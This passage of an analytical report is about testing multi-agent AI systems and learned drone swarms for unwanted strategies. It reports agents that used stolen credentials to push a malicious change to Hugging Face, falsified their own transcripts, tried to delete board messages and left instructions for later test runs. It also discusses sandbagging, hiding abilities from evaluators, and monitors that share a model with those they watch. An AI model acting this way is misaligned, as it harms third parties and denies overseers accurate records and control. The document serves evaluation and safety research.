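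For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler selection rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the main board during the period under study. With the first set, this made about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them. They traced six more to an agent but not to a recorded action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or was missing a stretch of activity. They could not trace the remaining message.

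From this, Wijk and colleagues concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's messages, and a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity. The sample alone supports slightly weaker claims. With 95 percent confidence, 99 matches in 100 imply that the transcripts covered the agents behind at least 95 percent of messages, and 93 in 100 imply that they recorded between 86 and 97 percent of actions. A separate estimate suggested that 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity was lost when their environments restarted, which fits these figures.

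This method works because the board and the transcripts are separate records, so an action missing from one can still appear in the other. But it measures completeness only for activity that left a message on the main board. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned messages sent through the shared service. Agents also exchanged some files elsewhere.

The larger gap is that the fuller set excluded the tens of thousands of agents whose transcripts never mentioned the board. If some of them had used a different unwanted strategy on their own, the investigators would still have traced 99 of the 100 messages.

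### What the AI readers missed

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators themselves read many of the messages and chosen parts of the transcripts.

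They ran twelve searches over the full set. In each one, the model looked for a specified kind of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. One search was for agents that had tried to warn a human. It found between three and six that briefly considered doing so, and none that did. The searches also missed things:

- The search for other communication channels missed one that turned up in the search for deleted messages.
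- An early search for deception did not pick up that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators found this only during their third visit, after they had already submitted two versions of their report.
- A search designed to find falsified records identified 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the set, but missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board.

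If the investigators had stopped after the second visit, they would not have reported that agents had succeeded in falsifying records, and a reader of their report might have concluded that none had.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

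GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that the method would fail completely if the models were scheming together. This objection is serious for any finding that a behavior was absent. It matters much less for the finding that the attack happened, because the investigators could check quoted passages against the records and Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from a different family. Using a different model to read the transcripts would have reduced this risk, although that model could still have made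 mistakes.

### Records that the agents had altered

All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, although they also looked for subtler or more extensive changes. They argue that if agents had learned to erase all evidence of tampering, some intermediate attempts should have been visible. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on those attempts being detectable, and the searches had already missed some simple cases.

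The investigators also could not rule out changes to the message board. OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents gained broad control of the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and they think significant changes are unlikely. But they had no transcripts of the later break-in.

OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if those transcripts came from other logs. An analyst would then need to know which log a transcript came from before relying on it.

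### Strong evidence of one strategy, weak evidence about others

Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the attack in great detail, including when agents joined and what they were trying to achieve. Among 533 agents already active on the board, participation in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent on July 11. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the same coordinator. The investigators also learned from the fuller records that a recurring word on the board, which they had taken for a phase of a joint project, was an agent's name.

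The high participation rate covers only agents that had found the board. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, which may also explain why none of them reported it. The rate therefore does not estimate how an average agent would have responded to the same invitation.

To conclude that the agents had no other unwanted strategy, the investigators would have needed a detection rate for strategies they did not already know about. Nearly complete records did not provide that rate, because the AI readers could overlook a strategy even if it was fully recorded. Planting examples in the transcripts could have measured the rate for the planted behaviors, but not for behaviors nobody thought to plant.

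The agreed scope also excluded several questions, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. For its own four incidents, Anthropic has since given METR access to transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred. Broader access like this lets investigators look for a pattern, though they could still miss one.

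### Test runs that influenced each other

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found coordination between agents in test runs that it had treated as separate. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers all 122 runs of the test in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organizations. Agents from seven models each tried to solve a security challenge. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Agents in later runs found and used these.

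AISI identified 19 actions beyond the test's scope, in 10 of the runs. If the runs had been independent, the true share of runs with such actions would probably be between 4 and 15 percent. But one run could make misconduct more likely in the next, and most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained activity, so the uncertainty is greater.

The same problem affects clean runs, because the rule of three requires independent trials and agents that can contact each other are not independent. OpenAI's batch of 1,200 agents was closer to one trial than to 1,200 for testing whether agents would form a group.

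As at OpenAI, some of AISI's agents had reason to think their task was impossible, because a faulty prompt suggested there was no permitted solution. Agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed, so an impossible task can't be the full explanation. AISI discovered the problem because its security team noticed unusual network traffic, and it reviewed all the runs only after that. It is now auditing earlier evaluations for similar behavior it may have missed.

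### What applies to the search drones

Drone operators could also estimate how complete their records are by checking a sample against a second record, such as a ground radar log. They would need to check what kind of data was missing as well as how much, because when a drone is shot down, its flight log may be lost too. In the earlier example of 5,000 runs and 60,000 tracks, the team lost 210 drones, ten of which were bait. If only the lost drones' tracks were missing, the records would be 99.65 percent complete but contain no bait tracks. A random sample of 100 tracks would have a 70 percent chance of finding none missing.

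The operators should also avoid choosing recordings only because they show a strategy someone already suspects. They should test situations where the team can't do well by its usual methods. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the drones would not invent a new plan on the spot, but they may have learned one in training, as they did with bait.

Other problems from the incident are less relevant. The drones' networks output only flight commands, so they cannot rewrite a log or leave a message for a later run. Simulated runs are independent if the testers reset the simulator and choose each starting situation separately. Ordinary software can also search every track for a chosen feature with little computation, without using a language model to interpret the tracks.

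Wijk and colleagues learned why agents attacked Hugging Face largely from the agents' own messages and reasoning. The drones write neither, which puts their analyst at a serious disadvantage.

Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. Drone testers, however, can return a simulation to the moment before a loss, change the number of interceptors, and run it again many times. If a drone regularly flies into the defenses when the team is outnumbered, but not otherwise, its loss was probably not accidental.

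## Comparison with dangerous-capability evaluations of single models

Developers of large language models also have to decide what it means when a test finds nothing. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a single model can do a specific harmful thing, such as break into a computer network. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, so researchers have examined what it proves when a model fails to do the harmful thing in a test. Much of their reasoning also applies to agent teams, but an important difference is that the search drones are clearly able to use bait, and the open question is whether they will.

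### Why tests give only a lower bound on ability

A model that completes a task has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have it without the testers bringing it out. Testers' efforts to bring out the most a system can do are called elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound, because no principled method can confirm that elicitation was good enough.

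Their main example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data past the end of a program's allotted memory. The model exploited 5 percent of them. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent when it could try several times. Repeating the original test a thousand times would only have measured the 5 percent more precisely.

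Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that barely fails at every component of a dangerous task could also learn enough from the material it sees during the task to succeed. An earlier paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), lists other reasons a test can miss a danger: models sometimes have abilities that researchers haven't noticed, some threats have not occurred to anyone, and some abilities emerge only at greater scale.

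A failed attempt to elicit a dangerous ability is still some evidence that the model lacks it. As with a null result about a team, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the testers' methods would elicit the ability if it existed, which testers rarely know.

Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations could be enough in one case, at least in principle. If the only concern is misuse of a model, testers need to be better than any attacker at eliciting its abilities. They may have an advantage, such as access to a version without safety training, but they lose most of it if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define its network). For the search drones, the defenders are in the attackers' position, because their tactics determine whether the team uses bait. If testers could try everything the defenders can do, they would not need to worry about stranger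 situations.

### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, that concludes that a model could not cause some harm even if it tried. The model's failure in tests is only one of its premises. Barnett and Thiergart discuss several others that it needs:

- The test tasks are good substitutes for the real ones.
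- The testers brought out nearly everything the model can do.
- The model was trying, and did not deliberately underperform.
- The testers considered every important route to the harm.

A developer who wants the argument to cover a more capable model still in training also has to assume that milder warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart consider this assumption poorly supported. The dangerous ability could follow the warning signs before the next scheduled test, or the same change in training could produce both at once.

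When all the premises hold, the argument is strong because it doesn't depend on the model's intentions. But it can't rule out using a drone as bait, because that requires only abilities the team needs for its ordinary work. A drone that can fly to its search area can also fly into the defenses, and its teammates can already fly through a gap.

An inability argument can still put an upper bound on the damage. Suppose each drone flies at 15 meters per second and its battery lasts 20 minutes. It can then cover 18 kilometers in still air, so it cannot come down on a village 40 kilometers from the launch site. Because this limit comes from the battery and motors, it holds for any strategy the team has learned, including ones nobody has imagined.

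### Ability and tendency

Barnett and Thiergart distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do, which they call its propensities. Researchers sometimes test propensities with honeypots, which are situations where a model could do harm, apparently without being caught. A model that takes the opportunity has revealed a problem, but one that declines may have no harmful tendency, may have recognized the test, or may do harm only when given a different opportunity.

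A null result about an agent team is usually a claim about tendency, which has to be tested differently from ability. To measure ability, testers can tell a language model to attempt the harmful task and help it as much as possible. To measure tendency, they have to avoid such instructions, because what a model does when told to is weak evidence of what it does unprompted. Nakamura and colleagues therefore tested agents with and without an instruction to collude. The drones take no instructions, so testers can influence them only by creating situations for them to respond to.

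### What an evaluator cannot distinguish

An evaluator also has to recognize an ability or a strategy once a test has brought it out. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) studies the limits of such recognition mathematically. The theory groups inputs that a given agent cannot tell apart into classes, which together form a partition. It assumes that the agent always gives the same reply to inputs in the same class.

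In a small example, the inputs are 20 worked solutions to problems. Each has valid or flawed reasoning and ends in an answer from 0 to 9. A judge reads only the final answers, so it sorts the solutions into ten pairs. It sends each solution to a model and accepts any reply that looks the same to it as what it sent. Consider three models:

- A careful reader sees both the reasoning and the answer. It always returns a valid solution with the same answer.
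- A skimmer sees only the answer and also returns a valid solution with that answer.
- A misreader sees only the answer and mistakes every 8 for a 3.

The careful reader and the skimmer give identical replies and pass all 20 tests, so the judge cannot discover that the careful reader can recognize flawed reasoning. The misreader fails at least one test because it gives the same reply to a solution ending in 3 as to one ending in 8. The judge can therefore detect when a model misses a distinction the judge makes, but cannot detect any further distinctions the model can make. An alarm that went off at every failure would flag the misreader, which is honest, but would never flag the careful reader, even if it were hiding its ability.

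Suppose we add a second judge who checks the reasoning. A cooperative careful reader can now prove its ability by returning flawed solutions when it receives them. A careful reader that is hiding its ability can keep returning valid solutions, and it will fail on the ten flawed ones exactly as the skimmer does. Mahran proves more generally that no evaluator who sees only behavior can distinguish a system from a weaker one that it imitates exactly.

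This result is nearly a truism, since an observer can't tell apart two systems that always behave alike. Mahran proves only that the imitation is possible, not that a real model could manage it or would try. The theory is more useful for choosing a remedy. Changing the model might expose exact imitation, which harder questions can't do. Mahran cites experiments by Tice and colleagues, who told models to underperform and then added random noise to their weights. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the underlying ability.

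The theory also implies that an extra evaluator adds information only if it can distinguish two cases that the existing evaluators confuse. A second analyst, however skilled, would therefore be no better at telling bait from ordinary losses if they used the same features of the drones' recordings. A radar log of the interceptors' turns would help.

### What the theory assumes, and how teams differ

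A model that confuses two inputs is certain to fail only if the evaluator tests both of them. Mahran acknowledges that testing every input is infeasible. For twelve drones with 10^36 possible arrangements, testers can't even be sure of the lower bound.

The theory also assumes that a system carries nothing over from one test to the next. Simulated drones satisfy this assumption if the testers treat each run as a single test and reset everything afterwards. Some agents in the AISI incident violated it by leaving accounts and instructions for later runs.

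Finally, the theory compares an evaluator with one examinee. Mahran notes that the main result does not model even two agents debating before a judge. Testers could treat the drone team as a single examinee, but its members can't necessarily pool what they see. If one drone detects seven interceptors and another detects eight different ones, their combined detections show that the team of twelve is outnumbered, but neither drone has that information unless they can communicate. The theory allows an examinee to act on any distinction it perceives, so it could overestimate what such a team can do.

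For small controllers, knowing what the network perceives can also put an upper bound on what its behavior can depend on. Suppose each drone's network receives the positions of only the three nearest interceptors. If those three move in the same way, the network gets the same input whether there are eight interceptors or fifteen. The total number therefore cannot itself be the trigger for bait, although something correlated with it, such as how close the nearest three come, still could be. Testers can establish this from the sensor design without running any tests.

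### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines claims about ability and tendency in its safety argument for the company's own models. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also argues that they are very unlikely to have unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive, meaning harmful tendencies in general and not only in particular contexts. For context-dependent misalignment, which resembles a strategy with a trigger, it argues that the expected harm is low. It lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

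METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

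Their agreement therefore depends mostly on an inability argument, which will weaken as models become more capable, even if every alignment test finds no problems. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

In March, METR (2026) had raised similar doubts about a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic outcomes was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which is in effect its detection rate. The model might have recognized the tests, and the assessment had missed some minor misbehavior that was already known, so METR suspected that it had missed other misbehavior too.

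METR also wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is much better evidence against frequent, conspicuous failures than against rare or unnoticed ones.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. The report also states that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

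Drone operators who cannot rule out bait could take a similar precaution by adding a fixed rule to the flight software that rejects any command to enter the defended zone, whatever the network outputs. If the rule worked, the drones could not take an action that bait requires, so the operators could make an inability argument. The drones would also be unable to search that zone, which the operators may be unwilling to give up.

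### One model and a team compared

The table compares the usual test of a single language model with a characterization of a team of small trained controllers.

| Point of comparison | One language model | Team of small trained controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual question | Can it do the harmful thing? | Will it use an unwanted strategy in some situation? |
| What a clear case proves | The model has the ability | The team has the strategy, if the behavior recurs with the situation and serves an end |
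| Ways to bring it out | Instructions, tools, scaffolding, further training | New opponents, teammates, team sizes and starting situations |
| What can change later without retraining | Prompts, tools and scaffolding | Opponents, team size and membership |
| Possible actions | Anything it can write or do with its tools | A small set, such as flight commands |
| Cost of many runs | High for long tasks | Low in simulation |
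| Evidence apart from actions | Internal activity and, often, written reasoning | Internal activity only |
| Deliberate underperformance | Possible | Very unlikely, though selection can have a similar effect |

Teams of language models have most of the difficulties in both columns.

Testing each member of a team separately is not enough, because agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose a harmful task has three steps, and each of three agents succeeds 90 percent of the time at a different step and 5 percent of the time at the other two. An agent working alone completes the whole task with probability 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about once in 440 attempts. If testers give each agent 100 attempts, there is about a 51 percent chance that all 300 fail. If each agent instead takes the step it is best at, the team succeeds 0.9³ = 73 percent of the time.

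In that example, a group has an ability that its members almost entirely lack. Agents that are safe individually can also be unsafe as a group without any division of labor. Each agent in Anthropic's job-queue experiment made requests at a rate that would have been harmless if it had run alone. Deka and Sycara's decoys came from five identical policies, and a lone attacker has no teammate to act as a decoy for.

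Evaluating teams takes more work than evaluating single models because the same models can be combined in many ways. A developer can evaluate ten language models separately, but those ten models can form 120 different teams of three, or 220 if a team may include several copies of the same model. Varying the team's size and the situations it faces multiplies the number of tests further.

Small controllers are easier to evaluate in some ways. Testers can freeze the policies so that the drones fly with exactly the networks that were tested. Language-model developers can also keep the weights fixed, but GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5 to 100 percent without any change to its weights. Rewording a prompt or adding a web browser can't improve a drone's performance. New opponents can still bring out new behavior, but the testers know which commands the drones can issue and can simulate millions of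 runs with little computation.

### What elicitation means for a team

For a team, elicitation means changing whatever the agents respond to. Training a new opponent is probably the most powerful method, as the attacks on KataGo suggest. Testers of the drone team could train the interceptors by rewarding them for each run in which one drone enters the defenses and the others cover more ground as a result. The interceptors would then learn to create situations that favor using a drone as bait. The interceptors' speed, number and sensors should stay within what real defenders could have.

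Testers can also change the teammates. They could replace one drone with a simple program that flies into the defenses, and see whether the other eleven move through the gap this opens. If they do, the team can carry out that half of the strategy. This is weak evidence of a tendency to use bait, because any drones that avoid interceptors would move into the space the interceptors had left. Testers would learn more by keeping one trained drone, giving it eleven teammates from other training runs, and seeing whether it still flies into the defenses when the team is outnumbered. If it does, its tendency doesn't depend on the teammates it trained with.

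In a team of language models, testers can replace one member with an agent that invites the others to break a rule, then count how many accept. That count measures how easily a strategy spreads once an agent proposes it, but not how often an agent would propose one, so testers also need runs without the planted member. They can also add or remove a private channel, as Nakamura and colleagues did, or give the team a task that it cannot complete by permitted means.

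Further training is harder to interpret. Barnett and Thiergart note that testers can use it to reveal a hidden ability only if they have suitable examples to train on, which they don't for a danger nobody has thought of. Drone testers could retrain the team briefly with a reward for using bait, but if the team then used it, the extra training might have taught the strategy instead of revealing it. To help separate these explanations, the testers could give the same training to control teams that had originally learned under a heavy penalty for flying into the defenses and had never used bait in a wide search. If the team under test started baiting after 1,000 runs and the controls took 50,000, the tested team probably already had most of the strategy. But the penalty could have slowed the controls, so the testers would still need to find a situation in which the team uses bait without retraining.

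## What testing rules for autonomous weapons and robot swarms require

Testers can keep training new opponents and swapping teammates, but eventually someone has to decide whether to use the team. Governments have rules about the evidence this decision requires for weapons. The main U.S. rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

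The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to the twelve search drones. It would apply if the operators armed them, even though the drones' networks and their tendency to use bait would be the same.

### Whether the 2023 version is still current

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to June 5, 2026, so the update was due by September 3. It was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discussed what it should contain. In early December, public reporting did not make clear whether the Pentagon had issued it. Congress may also intervene. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes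 draft legislation in both chambers, which may or may not pass.

The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, "without failure, under given conditions". Read literally, this rules out failures only under those conditions. Under its definition of robustness, a system should also maintain its level of performance outside the intended conditions. A drone team that uses bait when outnumbered could meet this definition, because baiting keeps its score high.

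Officials also had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Some of these methods may be classified.

### What "sufficient confidence" means

Under the 2023 directive, testing has to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and that it is robust enough to "minimize" the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary defines "minimize" as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and specifies that it does not mean the lowest possible risk.

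The directive therefore requires evidence that unintended engagements are rare, but it doesn't specify how rare. Testers need that limit to plan their work, since supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 takes 1,000 times as many runs without an unintended engagement as supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000. The directive makes one senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and others responsible for test standards and guidance on AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

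An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. A drone that flies into the defenses to draw off interceptors has not used force, so an armed team could use bait often and still meet this part of the standard. Baiting might count as a failure in the directive's broader sense, which includes not performing as intended, but the "acceptable levels" apply only to unintended engagements.

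The directive also requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which is close to a behavioral characterization. But the directive does not prescribe a method or a detection rate, so an analyst could comply by looking carefully and finding nothing, even if the team had a strategy like baiting. Tests of AI components must confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", but designers are unlikely to have written a requirement against a strategy they hadn't imagined.

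Under the directive, developers have to demonstrate before fielding a weapon that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior discovered in operation. No part of the directive requires proof that unwanted behavior is absent.

### Changes after fielding

After a weapon's initial operational testing, any change requires further tests to check that critical safety features still work. These tests should also identify new "operating states", and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order more tests of each one. This approach works well for software with distinct modes, such as searching, returning and landing. But retraining can change how a drone searches without adding a mode, so a tester who checked only for new modes could miss a new strategy.

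Three senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They have to approve a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to put it outside the earlier approval. The number of units is not on this list, and the directive has no separate rules for swarms. Officials could decide that 40 drones have a different mission from 12, or they could treat them as more of the same approved weapon. The second choice would be dangerous for a team like the simulated swarms that Batra and colleagues tested, which collided far more often as they grew.

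Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Just Security notes that militaries sometimes operate a weapon with less autonomy than it is capable of. For example, the drone maker Anduril says its Altius drones can carry out a whole mission, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether they attacked. Requiring an operator's approval prevents a drone from choosing its own target, but it doesn't prevent baiting, because the operator doesn't approve the role each drone plays in reaching the target.

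It can also be unclear what a swarm's operator has approved. In Just Security's example, a commander sends a swarm against a particular tank formation, but the tanks scatter before it arrives. The current definitions don't settle whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks.

### Five robots in a cloakroom

Civilian researchers have written stricter requirements for swarms. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies robots that fetch items in a public cloakroom. Five robots move at random around an arena 3.7 meters square that contains three carriers, which are small platforms for transporting objects. When a robot finds a carrier, it moves under it, lifts it and takes it to a deposit area along one wall. The robots follow programmed rules instead of learned policies, but the researchers focus on group behavior that nobody could predict from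 those rules alone.

The requirements come from AERoS, a six-stage process for assuring the safety of emergent behavior in swarms. Several of the same researchers published it in 2023, adapting earlier guidance on machine learning. Abeywickrama and colleagues write that AERoS emphasizes specifying safe behavior for the swarm as a whole rather than for each robot. That is the right level for a requirement against baiting, but someone has to think of baiting beforehand to include it.

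The study uses these requirements:

- No robot may ever enter a red zone, 85 by 185 centimeters, in front of the fire exit.
- No more than one robot at a time may enter an amber zone, which extends 50 centimeters around the red one.
- Fewer than 10 percent of the robots may stand still outside the deposit area for more than ten seconds. With five robots, this means none, since one robot is already 20 percent.

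Unlike the Pentagon's standard, these requirements allow no violations. The researchers tested the fire-exit requirement in two simulations and with physical robots. In the simple simulation, robots always recognized objects correctly. The detailed one had realistic physics and noise, and ran the same code as the physical robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds, and the table gives the number of seconds in each condition.

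| | Simple simulation | Detailed simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| A robot in the red zone | 14 (7%) | 46 (23%) | 73 (37%) |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | Not given | 11 | 44 |
| A single robot in the amber zone | Not given | 31 | 80 |

Robots entered the red zone in all three kinds of test, so the swarm does not meet the requirement. The simulation figures don't show how many of the 1,000 simple trials included a violation, because they are shares of time in models built from data averaged over all the trials.

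Abeywickrama and colleagues also used a model checker, a program that examines every possible path through a model, to test about 55 properties. It found a path that reached the red zone at the eleventh time step. This kind of check can prove that a model never reaches a forbidden state. But the researchers built their models from simulation data, so finding no violations would have been weak evidence about behavior that the simulations never produced.

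### Why five physical trials could not settle the rate

The simple simulation had 200 times as many trials as the physical test, but its robots spent less than a fifth as much time in the red zone. The five physical trials were more realistic but too few to give a reliable rate, since the robots move at random and any two trials will differ. Abeywickrama and colleagues thought the gap between simulation and reality might narrow over many trials, but judged physical tests too expensive to check this. Even if all five trials had been free of violations, the upper limit on the violation rate would have been 45 percent. Reducing that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 trials without a violation.

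The cameras that tracked the robots also sometimes lost sight of them, for example when a robot was under a carrier. Position data were available only 79 to 90 percent of the time, and the longest gap lasted nearly 23 seconds. A robot could enter the red zone and leave again in that time, so even a recording that showed no violation would not have ruled one out.

Drone developers would probably have the same imbalance, with millions of simulated runs and a few real flights. The flights would be too few to measure a rare strategy, but developers could use them to check the simulator. If the simulator is wrong by a factor of five about something common, such as how long drones spend near the defenses, developers have little reason to trust its estimate for something rare.

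### Limits on use

Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest keeping the robots away from the fire exit by marking it with a Bluetooth beacon, programming the robots to avoid the area, and then repeating the tests. Limits like this can reduce the risk from strategies that testers have missed. The table shows what five kinds of limit would do for the search drones.

| Limit | What it would stop | What it would not stop |
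|---|---|---|
| Restricting flights to the sea off the coast | A lost drone falling on a village | Baiting over the sea, or defenders mistaking it for an attack |
| Always launching twelve drones | Strategies that appear only in larger teams | Strategies that appear when losses shrink the team |
| Monitoring every mission | Repeated use of a strategy the monitor recognizes | The first use, or a strategy it does not recognize |
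| A hard-coded ban on entering the defended zone | Any strategy that requires entry, even one nobody has imagined | Luring interceptors from just outside the zone |
| Retesting after retraining | New strategies that the tests bring out | Strategies that the same tests would miss |

The hard-coded ban is the strongest of these, but it depends on each drone having an accurate estimate of its position. If jamming can shift that estimate by 500 meters, the boundary has to be at least 500 meters outside the zone. The networks also never had a command blocked in training, so the ban puts them in a new situation, and testers need to run the team with the ban switched on.

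A team launched at a fixed size can still shrink during the mission. If twelve drones face eight interceptors and lose five, the remaining seven are outnumbered, and one may act as bait. Operators could order the team home before it gets that small.

Monitoring can greatly reduce how often a team uses an unwanted strategy. Suppose the drones bait in one mission out of 1,000, or about ten times in 10,000 missions. If a monitor has an independent 90 percent chance of recognizing each case, and the operators ground the team after the first alarm, the average falls from ten cases to about 1.1. Monitoring helps much less if a single case could cause a disaster.

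The directive requires a monitoring regime before the senior officials approve a weapon for fielding, but some projects may not have firm plans for one. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked ten officials about ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so the survey doesn't establish how common the problem is.

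Operators can also restrict the team to situations that the tests covered, such as those with no more than eight interceptors. This would prevent baiting even if nobody had identified its trigger. But the defenders decide how many interceptors to send, and the drones might not detect the ninth in time to withdraw.

### Fielding a team on such evidence

The argument for fielding the drones is that crewed aircraft may otherwise have to search the same defended coast. A drone team that uses bait in one mission out of 1,000 could still be much safer than sending people. Requiring proof that a team has no unwanted strategies would also rule out nearly every learned team, including those that would save lives.

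Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026, according to NPR, that the risks to national security of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This could be true of a particular system, but supporting the claim requires an estimate of those impacts. A clean test result gives little basis for that estimate if nobody knows how often the tests would miss an unwanted strategy. The argument is also more convincing when a failure would destroy the operators' own drone than when it would harm villagers who never agreed to the risk.

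Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that testing and simulation alone do not provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots, and recommend adding mathematical proof. For a learned team, a proof of the hard-coded ban is much more realistic than a cutoff proof about the networks, because programmers wrote the ban.

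Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the United States to make its reviews under the directive transparent, to limit waivers, and to work for a treaty that would prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. The directive allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Greater transparency would help even people who favor fielding these weapons, because they can't tell from an approval alone whether "sufficient confidence" came from 300 runs or three million, or whether the analysts could have recognized bait if they had seen it.
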